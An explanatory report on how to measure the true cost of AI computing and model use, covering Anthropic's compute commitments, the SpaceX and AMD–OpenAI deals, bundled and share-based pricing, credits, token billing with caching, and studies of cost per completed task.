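The earlier figures show how to break down such a total. In September, Reuters reported from a confidential draft that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, gives amounts that add up almost exactly to that total. The largely firm part is $413.7 billion, made up of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion of equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, and more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD.

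Anthropic gave its own total, $895.4 billion, on 2 November. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of this either depended on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or came with a right to terminate. Such a total can also be too low. Anthropic's excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

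An analyst has to read the terms of each contract to decide how much of it to count:

| Contract term | Example from Anthropic's filings | What to count as firm |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending with a shortfall payment | Google, $121.3 billion to July 2033 | The whole minimum |
| Minimum with a right to cancel late capacity | Microsoft, $44.9 billion to June 2033 | The capacity Microsoft delivers |
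| Exit on notice | SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion to 2029 | Payments up to the earliest exit date |
| Condition on the supplier | Nscale, up to $44.6 billion | Nothing until Nscale finds financing |
| Estimate with no fixed amount | More Google chips, $125 billion to $150 billion | Nothing, with the estimate shown separately |

Of the terms in these contracts, the minimums in the first row are the most like ordinary debt. Anthropic wrote in the confidential draft, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Amazon's $110 billion agreement has a similar clause, and Anthropic can cancel it only if Amazon seriously breaches it. If Anthropic bought $88 billion of services over the contract's life, it would owe Amazon another $22 billion, and each dollar of services would have cost it $1.25.

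Microsoft's contract protects the seller less, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). A contract can also end if the supplier fails to meet its conditions. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Patience wrote that Anthropic could terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, because Lambda had missed a lease deadline.

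The effective price also depends on when payments are due. By 10 November Anthropic's compute commitments had reached $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion, or about 8 per cent, was due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic expected to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That leaves about $449 billion, nearly all of it for 2031 to 2045. If Anthropic paid this in equal yearly amounts and its cost of capital were 8 per cent a year, it would be worth about $185 billion in September 2026.

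### The SpaceX contract

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX has the widest gap between the headline price and the amount the buyer is committed to pay. SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and that either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). Payments over the full term would total nearly $45 billion, the figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

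If Anthropic could give notice at any time, it was committed to about three months of fees, or $3.75 billion. Musk instead described the deal as a 180-day lease followed by a 90-day notice period, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). That would commit Anthropic to about nine months of fees, at most $11.25 billion. The firm commitment was therefore between 8 and 25 per cent of the headline figure.

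The companies then expanded the deal. According to Anthropic's later filings, the charge would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported that the $120.5 billion total was a ceiling on spending, and that the two agreements could not be ended on notice until their initial periods expired in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic could leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May. From the start of December until those exits, Anthropic would owe roughly $13 billion to $19 billion at the full rate, which is at most a sixth of the ceiling. The exact amount depends on how the monthly charge is divided between the agreements.

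SpaceX can also withdraw on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's capacity is secured for no longer than SpaceX's revenue. This kind of flexibility usually costs more. Anthropic disclosed that it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at a significantly higher cost than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. It did not name the supplier.

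Outsiders cannot calculate an hourly price from the SpaceX fee because it covered two sites, and SpaceX's disclosure did not give the number of chips at the second, Colossus II. Anthropic said in May that the first, Colossus 1, had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Dividing $1.25 billion by the hours those chips can run in a month gives about $7.78 per GPU-hour, more than three times SemiAnalysis's one-year price for an H100 that spring. The true price was lower because the fee also covered capacity at Colossus II.

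## Valuing bundles, credits and payments in shares

Like SpaceX's single fee for two sites, a price that covers different products, such as computing, model use and support, is hard to split. It is harder when part of the payment is in shares or credits. The analyst then has to put a money value on everything each side gave up and decide how much of the total was for the AI.

### Dividing the price of a bundle

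Suppose a cloud company sells a year of computing for $80 million, model use for $30 million and technical support for $10 million. It also sells all three as a bundle for $100 million, which is $20 million less than their combined separate prices. The cost of model use depends on how the analyst assigns that discount across the three.

| Treatment of the $20 million discount | Computing | Model use | Support |
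|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared in proportion to the separate prices | $66.7m | $25.0m | $8.3m |
| Assigned wholly to model use | $80.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| None assigned to model use | $62.2m | $30.0m | $7.8m |

Proportional sharing comes from accounting. Under ASC 606 and IFRS 15, the American and international standards for recording revenue, a seller divides the contract price among the distinct products in proportion to what each would sell for separately. The bundle costs 83.3 per cent of the combined separate prices, so the seller records $25 million for model use. Proportional sharing is the sensible default when nothing links the discount to a particular product.

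The result depends on accurate standalone selling prices. Under both standards, sellers should not presume that a list price is a standalone selling price. If most customers who buy the computing alone pay $60 million instead of $80 million, the three separate prices add up to the bundle's price of $100 million, so the bundle has no discount and model use costs $30 million.

Assigning the whole discount to model use follows a test from American competition law, which a federal appeals court adopted in *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth* (2008). PeaceHealth, an Oregon hospital group, offered insurers bigger discounts across all its services if they made it their only preferred provider. McKenzie, a smaller rival group, did not offer the most complex kinds of care and could not match the package. The court held that a judge should subtract the whole discount from the price of the service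 that the rival also sells, and ask whether the result is below the seller's incremental cost of providing it.

In the cloud example, a customer can buy computing and support separately for $90 million, so a rival that sells only models has to charge $10 million or less to compete with the bundle. If the cloud company spends $12 million to supply the model use, a rival with the same costs would lose money at that price, and the bundle fails the test. If the cloud company spends $8 million, the bundle passes. Even when a bundle fails, the plaintiff still has to prove the other elements of a monopoly claim. American courts disagree about the test. In an earlier case, *LePage's v. 3M* (2003), another appeals court found a bundled discount unlawful without requiring proof of a price below cost.

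The $10 million figure also suits a customer who has already decided to buy computing and support, since adding model use raises the bill from $90 million to $100 million. But this subtraction doesn't work as a general measure of what each product cost. It gives $60 million for computing and minus $10 million for support, so the three results add up to only $60 million of the $100 million the customer paid.

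An accountant can also reach $10 million by subtraction. If the seller has no established price for the model use, or charges widely varying prices for it, the standards let the seller value it by subtracting the known prices of the other products from the total. Use of a new model might therefore appear in the accounts at $10 million simply because the model has no price history.

Assigning none of the discount to model use is right when evidence links the discount to the other products. If the cloud company regularly sells computing and support together for $70 million instead of $90 million, the entire $20 million discount belongs to those two products, and the seller can record model use at $30 million under the standards. Without such evidence, $30 million is an upper limit for model use.

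Bundles can also include products the customer does not want. If this customer would never have paid for support, the products it needed would have cost $110 million separately, and proportional sharing puts the cost of its model use at $27.3 million. A report on the deal should give the $25 million figure, the range from $10 million to $30 million, and the source of each standalone price.

### Shares that a supplier gives to a customer

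In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD agreed to sell OpenAI enough AI chips to draw up to 6 gigawatts of electrical power. AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that the warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total.

OpenAI earns the shares by buying chips. The first batch vests, meaning OpenAI has earned it, after AMD delivers the first gigawatt. The last batch vests only if OpenAI, its affiliates or approved third parties buy all 6 gigawatts. Vesting also depends on AMD's share price reaching a series of targets, ending at $600, and on further technical and commercial conditions. OpenAI has firmly committed to buying only the first gigawatt. The warrant expires in October 2030.

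The warrant is a price cut because AMD gives OpenAI something of value in return for purchases. A shop that sells a coat for $100 and gives the customer $10 of its own shares has in effect sold the coat for $90. The warrant's text describes it as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply contract, and the two companies agreed to treat it as a "sales discount or allowance" for US income tax. The treatment under ASC 606 is the same, because a seller that pays a customer in cash or shares must deduct the payment from revenue unless the customer supplies something distinct in return.

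OpenAI's endorsement of AMD might justify a small deduction at most from the warrant's value when estimating the discount on the chips. DealStreetAsia's *OpenAI offered 10% stake in AMD after AI chip supply deal* reports that AMD's strategy chief, Mat Hein, called OpenAI a pioneer whose choice would bring in other customers, so AMD may have been partly paying for that endorsement. But the shares vest as OpenAI buys chips, whatever publicity it brings, and the two companies agreed not to treat the warrant as payment for services.

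OpenAI pays AMD's contract price in full, so the discount will not appear on an invoice. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost of the discount because their stakes shrink. AMD had 1.63 billion shares in January 2026 (AMD, 2026), so the full warrant would give OpenAI about 8.9 per cent of the enlarged company. If a cloud company buys the chips as an approved third party and rents them to OpenAI, the cloud company pays the bill and OpenAI gets the shares.

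### Choosing a date for the valuation

The warrant's value depends on AMD's share price, which has changed a lot since the deal. The price was $143.81 in June 2025, before the announcement, according to AMD's annual report, and $250.05 on 4 November 2025, according to Mint's *AMD stock falls nearly 4% despite strong Q3 results and guidance*. It reached a record of nearly $660 in early October 2026 and had fallen to $477.22 a month later, according to the German article *AMD-Aktie trotzdem schwächer* (2026).

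The size of the purchase is also uncertain. DealStreetAsia reported that AMD expected more than $100 billion in new revenue over four years from OpenAI and other customers. AMD (2026) later told investors that a similar deal with Meta would bring in "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". At a hypothetical $30 billion per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion. The table below uses both totals.

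| Date of share price | Value of 160 million shares | Share of $100bn in purchases | Share of $180bn in purchases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 27 June 2025 | $23.0bn | 23% | 13% |
| 4 November 2025 | $40.0bn | 40% | 22% |
| Early October 2026 | $105.6bn | 106% | 59% |
| Early November 2026 | $76.4bn | 76% | 42% |

At the October 2026 share price, and using the smaller total, the discount is 106 per cent, so AMD would be paying OpenAI to take the chips. The companies did not agree to a discount that large. Most of it comes from a rise in the value of AMD shares that neither company could count on when they signed.

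The table also assumes that every share vests, which was doubtful in 2025. If the final batch is a sixth of the total, or 26.7 million shares (AMD redacted the actual schedule), it appears to be worth $6.7 billion at the November 2025 share price. But it vests only if AMD's shares reach $600, at which price it would be worth $16 billion. An analyst who put the chance of that at 15 per cent would value the batch at $2.4 billion, or slightly less after allowing for the time until it vests.

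The announcement also changed the value. Quartz reported that AMD's shares rose by as much as 37 per cent that morning. An analyst who uses the price after the announcement counts investors' enthusiasm for the deal as part of AMD's discount.

The date on which to value the warrant depends on the purpose of the calculation. To find the price the companies agreed on, the analyst should estimate the warrant's value at signing, allowing for the chance that some shares never vest. If that estimate is $12 billion and the expected purchases are $120 billion, the discount is 10 per cent, even if AMD's share price later changes. Similarly, under American accounting rules, the seller deducts the warrant's value on the grant date from revenue as the customer buys, and reports later changes in that value due to the share price elsewhere in its accounts.

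A buyer deciding whether to order the next gigawatt should value the next batch of shares at the current share price, because it gets them only if it buys. At $477.22, a batch of 26.7 million shares is worth about $12.7 billion. If the gigawatt costs $30 billion and the other conditions are certain to be met, OpenAI's net cost is about $17.3 billion. Once a batch has vested and OpenAI is free to sell it, any further gain or loss comes from OpenAI's decision to keep the shares and doesn't change the price of the chips.

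AMD's accounts showed no discount for at least the first eight months. AMD (2026) disclosed that no shares had vested by 27 June 2026 under either OpenAI's warrant or the one it gave Meta, and that the warrants had not affected its results. AMD plans to record both as liabilities until they qualify as equity, so its later accounts may show large gains and losses on them that do not reflect any change in chip prices.

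### Suppliers that invest in their customers

AMD gave shares to a customer, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft have bought stakes in AI companies that also rent computers from them. Critics call these investments circular because an investor's cash can come back to it as cloud revenue.

A circular payment, in which a supplier invests in its own customer, lowers the customer's true cost only if the supplier overpays for the shares. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI company, which agrees to buy $8 billion of computing at market prices. If the shares are worth $10 billion, the price was fair and the computing cost $8 billion. If they are worth only $7 billion, the cloud company overpaid by $3 billion, and the computing cost $5 billion. If they are worth $12 billion, the AI company gave up an extra $2 billion to get the deal, and the computing cost $10 billion.

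The best evidence of what the shares are worth is the price paid at about the same time by investors who weren't also selling to the company. The computing price needs a similar check against what customers without a share deal paid, because a cloud provider can overpay for shares and recover the money by overcharging for computing.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, obtained internal documents from five companies in three such partnerships. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), has many passages blacked out and takes its dollar amounts from public reports. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google and at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any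 promise attached to Amazon's latest $4 billion. OpenAI's promise to Microsoft was reported only as "billions".

One of the cloud companies had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but the documents suggested that several companies regarded the two as linked. One listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it could resell the equipment or use it internally if its partner ran out of money, which limited its potential loss.

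The FTC staff also found that some partners' discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. For comparison, they calculated that Google publicly offered about 56 per cent off some GPU machines for a three-year commitment. The study did not cover the discounts other large customers negotiate privately, so it does not show whether the partners paid less because they were partners or because they were big. The companies' evidence ended in September 2024, before the largest contracts.

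Anthropic's prospectus gives more recent figures. US rules require a prospectus to list a company's dealings above $120,000 with related parties, who include directors, senior executives and holders of more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. The FTC staff cited press reports that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, so a supplier with a large stake might fall outside the 5 per cent test. An analyst should also read the notes on purchase commitments, leases and convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

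By October 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and conditionally promised $15 billion more, and Google had invested about $23 billion and conditionally promised $20 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic had to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google, so the money already invested equalled about 18 per cent of these commitments. In the FTC's earlier figures, the investments and the commitments were roughly equal. The later contracts are therefore much less circular, and Anthropic will have to find most of the money elsewhere.

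Anthropic seems to have needed little of its investors' money to pay for computing so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are larger relative to the investment. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is nearly $17 billion in one year, more than Microsoft had invested by October 2024. Some of it may be a share of OpenAI's revenue instead of a charge for computing.

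An investor's later profit is not part of the price of computing. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the roughly $8 billion Amazon had invested since 2023 had grown to about $74 billion on paper, based on a valuation of $380 billion for the whole company. Such gains can appear as losses in Anthropic's accounts. Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 includes $72.4 billion from the rising value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure over the same period, so adding the $72.4 billion would make its computing look about nine times as expensive as it was.

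Part of that $72.4 billion would belong in the price of computing if Anthropic gave Amazon better terms on the notes than other lenders would have required, in order to secure chips. The difference in value on the day they signed would be a payment for those chips. Cape Fear Advisors found a direct link between the financing and the computing in Amazon's accounts, which describe a credit facility that Anthropic can draw on through convertible notes as Amazon delivers computing capacity. The link shows that the companies negotiated the two together, but not which company got the better deal.

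Suppliers can also help a customer without investing or cutting a price. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt that a separate company raised to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If, for illustration, the guarantee lowers the interest rate by one percentage point, Anthropic saves $290 million a year in rent. A customer renting identical chips without a guarantor would not get this saving.

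Fees for reselling models can offset a discount on computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep part of the money. Anthropic's fees to these and other partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If a cloud company cuts Anthropic's computing bill by $500 million but raises its resale fees by $400 million, Anthropic gains $100 million. Anthropic's reported revenue also depends on whether it counts sales before or after those fees.

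### Credits given to customers and researchers

Companies usually announce gifts of credits at list price, and recipients can spend the credits only with the donor. The list price is rarely what the credits cost the donor or what they are worth to the recipient. If an AI laboratory gives a university $10 million in credits that expire after a year, for example, the cost to the laboratory and the value to the university will probably both differ from $10 million.

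| Measure | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Announced value | List prices | $10.0m |
| Credits used | The university uses 60% before they expire | $6.0m |
| Market price of that use | Similar customers pay 20% below list | $4.8m |
| Value to the university | The cash it would accept instead | $3.0m |
| Cost to the laboratory | 30 cents for each dollar used at list price | $1.8m |

The laboratory's cost is higher when it is short of chips. If serving the university means turning away customers who would have paid $4.8 million, the gift costs the laboratory $4.8 million in lost sales, less anything it saves by not serving them. In a quiet month, the gift might cost little more than the electricity.

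The credits are worth less to the university than their market price because it might have spent cash on a cheaper model from another company or on hiring a programmer. If it had already planned to spend $4.8 million with this laboratory, the credits would free that much of its budget and be worth the full amount. When the credits run out, researchers who have built their software around one company's models may have to pay full price or rewrite the software.

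In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix security flaws in important software. It pledged up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not selling to the public, and $4 million in cash donations to open-source security groups. The $100 million is a ceiling, and the final cost depends on how many credits the participants use.

Anthropic set the later price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If a participant uses five input tokens for every output token, $100 million buys 2 trillion input tokens and 400 billion output tokens. By the end of August, Anthropic was charging $10 and $50 for Claude Mythos 5.1, so the same number of tokens cost $40 million. The value of a pledge made in dollars therefore depends on a price that the donor sets and can change.

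Anthropic did not publish what the credits cost it. According to its accounts, it spent about 55 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, which would put the cost of $100 million in credits at roughly $55 million. The true figure is probably lower, since the 55 cents include the cost of training models, which Anthropic would have paid anyway. It could be higher if Mythos is unusually expensive to run or if the credits displaced paying customers.

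The benefit to participants is harder to estimate, and for some it may exceed the list price. The launch partners included Apple and JPMorganChase, which could have paid for the model themselves, so the credits mainly save them money. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program would probably not have bought access, and might value the credits at very little in cash. But if the model finds a serious flaw in that program, all its users benefit. Participants also got access to a model that others couldn't buy.

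### Public grants of computing time

Governments also give researchers computing time, and they or their partners often value it at commercial prices. Suppose a government grants a million GPU-hours on its own machines. The grant is worth $4 million at a cloud list price of $4.00 per GPU-hour, or $2.35 million at the $2.35 SemiAnalysis price for a one-year H100 contract in March 2026. If the government spends $1.80 per GPU-hour to own and run the machines, its cost is $1.8 million, less than half the value at list price.

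A donated package can combine items that cost the donor very different amounts. When the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, Nvidia pledged $24 million of computing and $6 million of software. Each researcher's computing time takes up chips that Nvidia could otherwise rent out, but an extra software licence costs Nvidia almost nothing unless the researcher would have bought one.

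To estimate a researcher's benefit, a funder can ask how much cash the researcher would accept in place of the grant. A researcher with $500,000 to spend on computing could have bought about 213,000 hours at $2.35 each, and the grant provides nearly five times as many. The grant would cost $2.35 million at that price, but the researcher might prefer $1 million in cash to spend partly on staff and data. During a shortage, the researcher might want more than $2.35 million, because cash would not secure any chips.

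The terms of a computing grant matter as much as the number of hours. Public machines may have older chips, long queues or limits on how long a job can run. If the queue is so long that a two-year project can use only half of a one-million-hour grant, the project has received 500,000 hours.

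## Working out what model use costs the buyer

Unlike a researcher with a grant of GPU-hours, a customer who pays by the token does not know in advance how much computing their money will buy. The number of tokens depends on how the customer's software builds its requests and how much reasoning the model does before it answers, so two customers on the same price list can pay very different amounts for the same work.

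### The token bill

Sellers price each request separately and then add any fees for tools:

Charge for one request = (fresh input × input rate + cache writes × write rate + cache reads × read rate + output × output rate) × service multiplier

Total bill = (all request charges + tool fees) × (1 − negotiated discount)

Fresh input is text the seller has not stored. A cache write stores text for reuse, and a cache read reuses it in a later request. Output includes the model's reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for but usually cannot see. The service multiplier is 0.5 for batch work and 2 for fast service on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Keeping processing in one region multiplies the charge by a further 1.1 on recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

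In October 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gave these rates per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Part of the bill | Normal request | Long request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fresh input | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| Cache writes | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Cache reads | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Output, including reasoning | $20.00 | $30.00 |

Suppose a job sends 1 million input tokens and receives 20,000 output tokens. With no caching, the input costs $4.00 and the output $0.40, for a total of $4.40. If 80 per cent of the input comes from the cache, the fresh input costs $0.80, the cached input $0.32 and the output $0.40. The total falls to $1.52.

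The $1.52 leaves out the cost of filling the cache. Suppose the job has 20 requests of 50,000 tokens each, and 40,000 tokens in each request are the same instructions. Storing the instructions on the first request costs 20 cents, and reading them on the other 19 costs 30 cents in total. With the other charges, the job costs $1.70. If the cache expires during pauses and the software has to store the instructions five times in all, the job costs $2.44.

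The bill also depends on the size of each request. If the software sends the same million tokens in two uncached requests of 500,000, the long-request rates double the input charge and bring the bill to $8.60. Anthropic charges the same headline rates of $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, but adds no surcharge for long requests and charges half as much as OpenAI for cache reads. On that model, the uncached job costs $4.40 however the software divides it, and the job with 80 per cent cached input costs $1.36 before write fees.

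Buyers often estimate output from the length of the answers, which leaves out reasoning tokens. If the model produces 100,000 reasoning tokens in addition to 20,000 tokens of visible text, the job costs $3.52 instead of $1.52.

Tools add a fee and extra tokens. Both companies charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each, and the results then count as input. Resending 10,000 tokens of search results in 20 later requests costs 8 cents with caching or 80 cents without it. Tool descriptions also count as input. Anthropic's standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to each request, which costs 53 cents over 20 uncached requests on Opus 5.5.

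The buyer applies the negotiated discount last, and only to the charges that the contract covers. Stanford is unusual among large customers in publishing its rates. Its *AI API Gateway Rates* lists OpenAI and Anthropic models that staff and students can use at half the standard price for input and output. If the discount also covers cached tokens, which have no separate line in the rate table, the $1.70 job costs a Stanford researcher 85 cents. The table does not show whether the sellers forgo the other half or the university pays it, so the researcher's price may differ from what Stanford pays.

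### Long conversations and the cache

Caching matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as web search or a code editor. At each step, the software normally sends the model the whole conversation so far. If every step adds 5,000 tokens, a 20-step task sends 1.05 million input tokens and a 40-step task sends 4.1 million. At $4 per million, doubling the steps raises the input bill from $4.20 to $16.40. If each step stores its new text and reads the rest from the cache, the input bill for the 40-step task falls to $2.56.

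In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PwC measured how much caching saves on real research tasks. They had agents answer questions by searching the web, with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions and 40 sessions for each model and caching method. With the best-performing method for each model, caching cut the bill by 41 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46 per cent on GPT-4o, 79 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80 per cent on GPT-5.2. Part of the gap between models probably comes from their rates, since cached tokens cost half the normal price on GPT-4o and a tenth on the other three.

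Lumer and colleagues measured the saving against software that got no benefit from the cache. A seller can reuse stored text only if a new request begins with exactly the same text, so they put a unique identifier at the start of every uncached prompt. Real software can prevent reuse by accident, for example by starting each prompt with the current time. A customer whose software already uses the cache well has made most of the saving and should not expect another 80 per cent.

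Lumer and colleagues also filled the cache with warm-up calls and recorded those tokens separately from the test sessions, so their reported savings leave out a cost that a customer running only one session would have to pay. With 50,000 tokens of instructions, caching cut the cost of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 session by 88 per cent, from 66.7 cents to 8.0 cents. Storing the instructions costs 18.75 cents at the price they used, so a session that has to store its own would cost about 25 cents, a saving of 62 per cent. The team measured cost and response time but not whether the answers were right.

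A seller can also change an agent's bill without changing the headline price. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it kept the base rates at $10 and $50 and cut the price of cache reads by 75 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). For the job with 80 per cent cached input, the bill before write fees fell from $3.80 to $3.20, but an index of headline token prices would have shown no change.

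### The cost of a completed task

Customers usually want a correct answer or a working program, not tokens. Cost per completed task is the total bill for a set of tasks, including failed attempts, divided by the number completed correctly. If one model costs 50 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $1.00 on average. A model that costs 90 cents per attempt and succeeds 95 per cent of the time is slightly cheaper, at about 95 cents per success.

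The gap grows when someone has to check the work. If reviewing each attempt takes $2 of a person's time, a success costs $5.00 with the cheaper model and $3.05 with the more expensive one. Wrong answers that nobody notices cost even more, but that cost does not appear on any bill.

The software around the model, known as a harness, can matter as much as the model. It decides what text the model sees, which tools it can use and how many times to call it. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), Pham, Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with several harnesses on tasks that require searching long documents. One task was to find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradicted the rest, and another was to find pairs of programs that do the same thing among 200. Dividing the reported cost per attempt by the share of correct answers gives the last column:

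| Task and harness | Correct | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Memos, one direct request | 44% | $1.17 | $2.66 |
| Memos, mini-swe-agent (file search and commands) | 100% | $0.58 | $0.58 |
| Memos, RLM (repeated calls on parts of the text) | 92% | $7.23 | $7.86 |
| Programs, one direct request | 44% | $0.78 | $1.77 |
| Programs, ReAct (search tools) | 52% | $2.68 | $5.15 |
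| Programs, RLM | 2% | $7.86 | $393 |

The token prices are the same in every row. The $393 figure is rough because it is based on very few successes, but the other differences are also large. ReAct had the best success rate on the program task but cost about three times as much per correct answer as a direct request. Each extra task it solved cost about $24, so it is the better choice only for a customer who values a solved task at more than that.

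### When the lower-priced model costs more

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, tested whether models with lower list prices also cost less to use. In the March 2026 version, they ran eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on 11,872 questions in nine sets, covering mathematics, science, programming, visual puzzles, general knowledge and open-ended chat. They defined a model's list price as its input rate plus its output rate, and its actual cost as the token bill for each set. Comparing all 28 pairs of models on each set gave 252 comparisons. In 55 of these, or 21.8 per cent, the model with the lower list price cost more.

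Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78 per cent below GPT-5.2's, but running it on all nine sets cost $643, against $527 for GPT-5.2. On one mathematics problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. The answers were about the same length, but the Gemini answer cost about 3.7 cents and the GPT-5.2 answer 1.4 cents.

The totals depend heavily on the mix of questions. MMLU-Pro, a set of 3,000 general-knowledge questions, cost $219 on Gemini 3 Flash and $35 on GPT-5.2. Without that set, Gemini 3 Flash would have cost $424 in total and GPT-5.2 $491, making Gemini 3 Flash the cheaper model, as its list price suggests. A customer whose work is unlike MMLU-Pro could reasonably have chosen Gemini 3 Flash.

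To find the cause, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill with reasoning tokens priced at zero. The average number of reversed pairs fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per set, and Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, rose from 0.563 to 0.873. Each set has 28 pairs, so tau follows directly from the number of reversals and the two results are one piece of evidence. The test is convincing evidence that reasoning tokens cause most of the reversals, but nobody can buy the models with free reasoning. Reasoning made up $626 of Gemini 3 Flash's $643, and the small remainder mostly follows list prices because every model received the same questions.

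The study's largest reversal is a weaker example because Claude Haiku 4.5 ran without extended reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku on MMLU-Pro despite its lower list price. Among models that all used reasoning, the largest gap highlighted in the study is 6.2 times, between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 on the same questions.

The May 2026 version added tasks for agents, bringing the total to 12 sets and 336 comparisons. The share of reversals rose to 32 per cent. Chen and colleagues attributed the cost differences mainly to reasoning tokens and the number of steps, since one model might take ten times as many steps as another on the same task. Both versions are consistent with Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which found that in an earlier generation of models, open-weight (downloadable) models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed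 ones. A model with a third of the price per token costs more overall if it uses four times as many tokens.

Costs also vary when the same model answers the same question again. Chen and colleagues put each of 60 mathematics questions to three models six times. On average, the run with the most reasoning tokens used 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest, and in the most extreme case 9.7 times as many. The typical variation was 29 per cent of the average, so the cost of a single answer is hard to predict. Over 1,000 similar questions, random differences of that size would mostly cancel out and change the total by about 1 per cent.

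The March study used list prices and no caching, ran each model at one reasoning setting, and did not combine cost with accuracy. Negotiated discounts could undo some of the reversals. A customer with a discount of more than 18 per cent from Google and none from OpenAI would have paid less for Gemini 3 Flash than for GPT-5.2 on the full set. Equal percentage discounts from both companies would have left the order unchanged. The rankings are now of mostly historical interest, because sellers have since replaced many of these models and the price of a given level of ability keeps changing.

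### Paying for more reasoning

Many models let the customer choose how much reasoning to use, through a setting usually called effort. OpenAI generally charges the same token price at every effort level in its ChatGPT Work and Codex products, so a higher setting raises the bill by using more tokens.

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, August 2026) reports an experiment that changed only the effort setting. Moon, a researcher at Brandeis University, gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics contest, five times each, with effort explicitly set to high, then repeated the test with the setting left out. With high effort, the average call cost 8.0 cents and 139 of 150 answers were correct. Without the setting, the average call cost 7.0 cents and 137 answers were correct. Each correct answer therefore cost 8.7 cents with the setting and 7.7 cents without it.

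This result is strange because high is the default effort level according to Anthropic's documentation, so the two kinds of request should have behaved alike. The 95 per cent interval for the extra cost, 0.2 to 2.0 cents a call, excludes zero. But the high-effort call came first in the queue in every pair, and all the calls were made on one day, so changes in the service during the session might explain the gap. The interval for accuracy runs from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 4.7, which is too wide to rule out a benefit worth paying for. Moon's test gives customers a stronger reason to record the exact settings of each request than to conclude that high effort wastes money.

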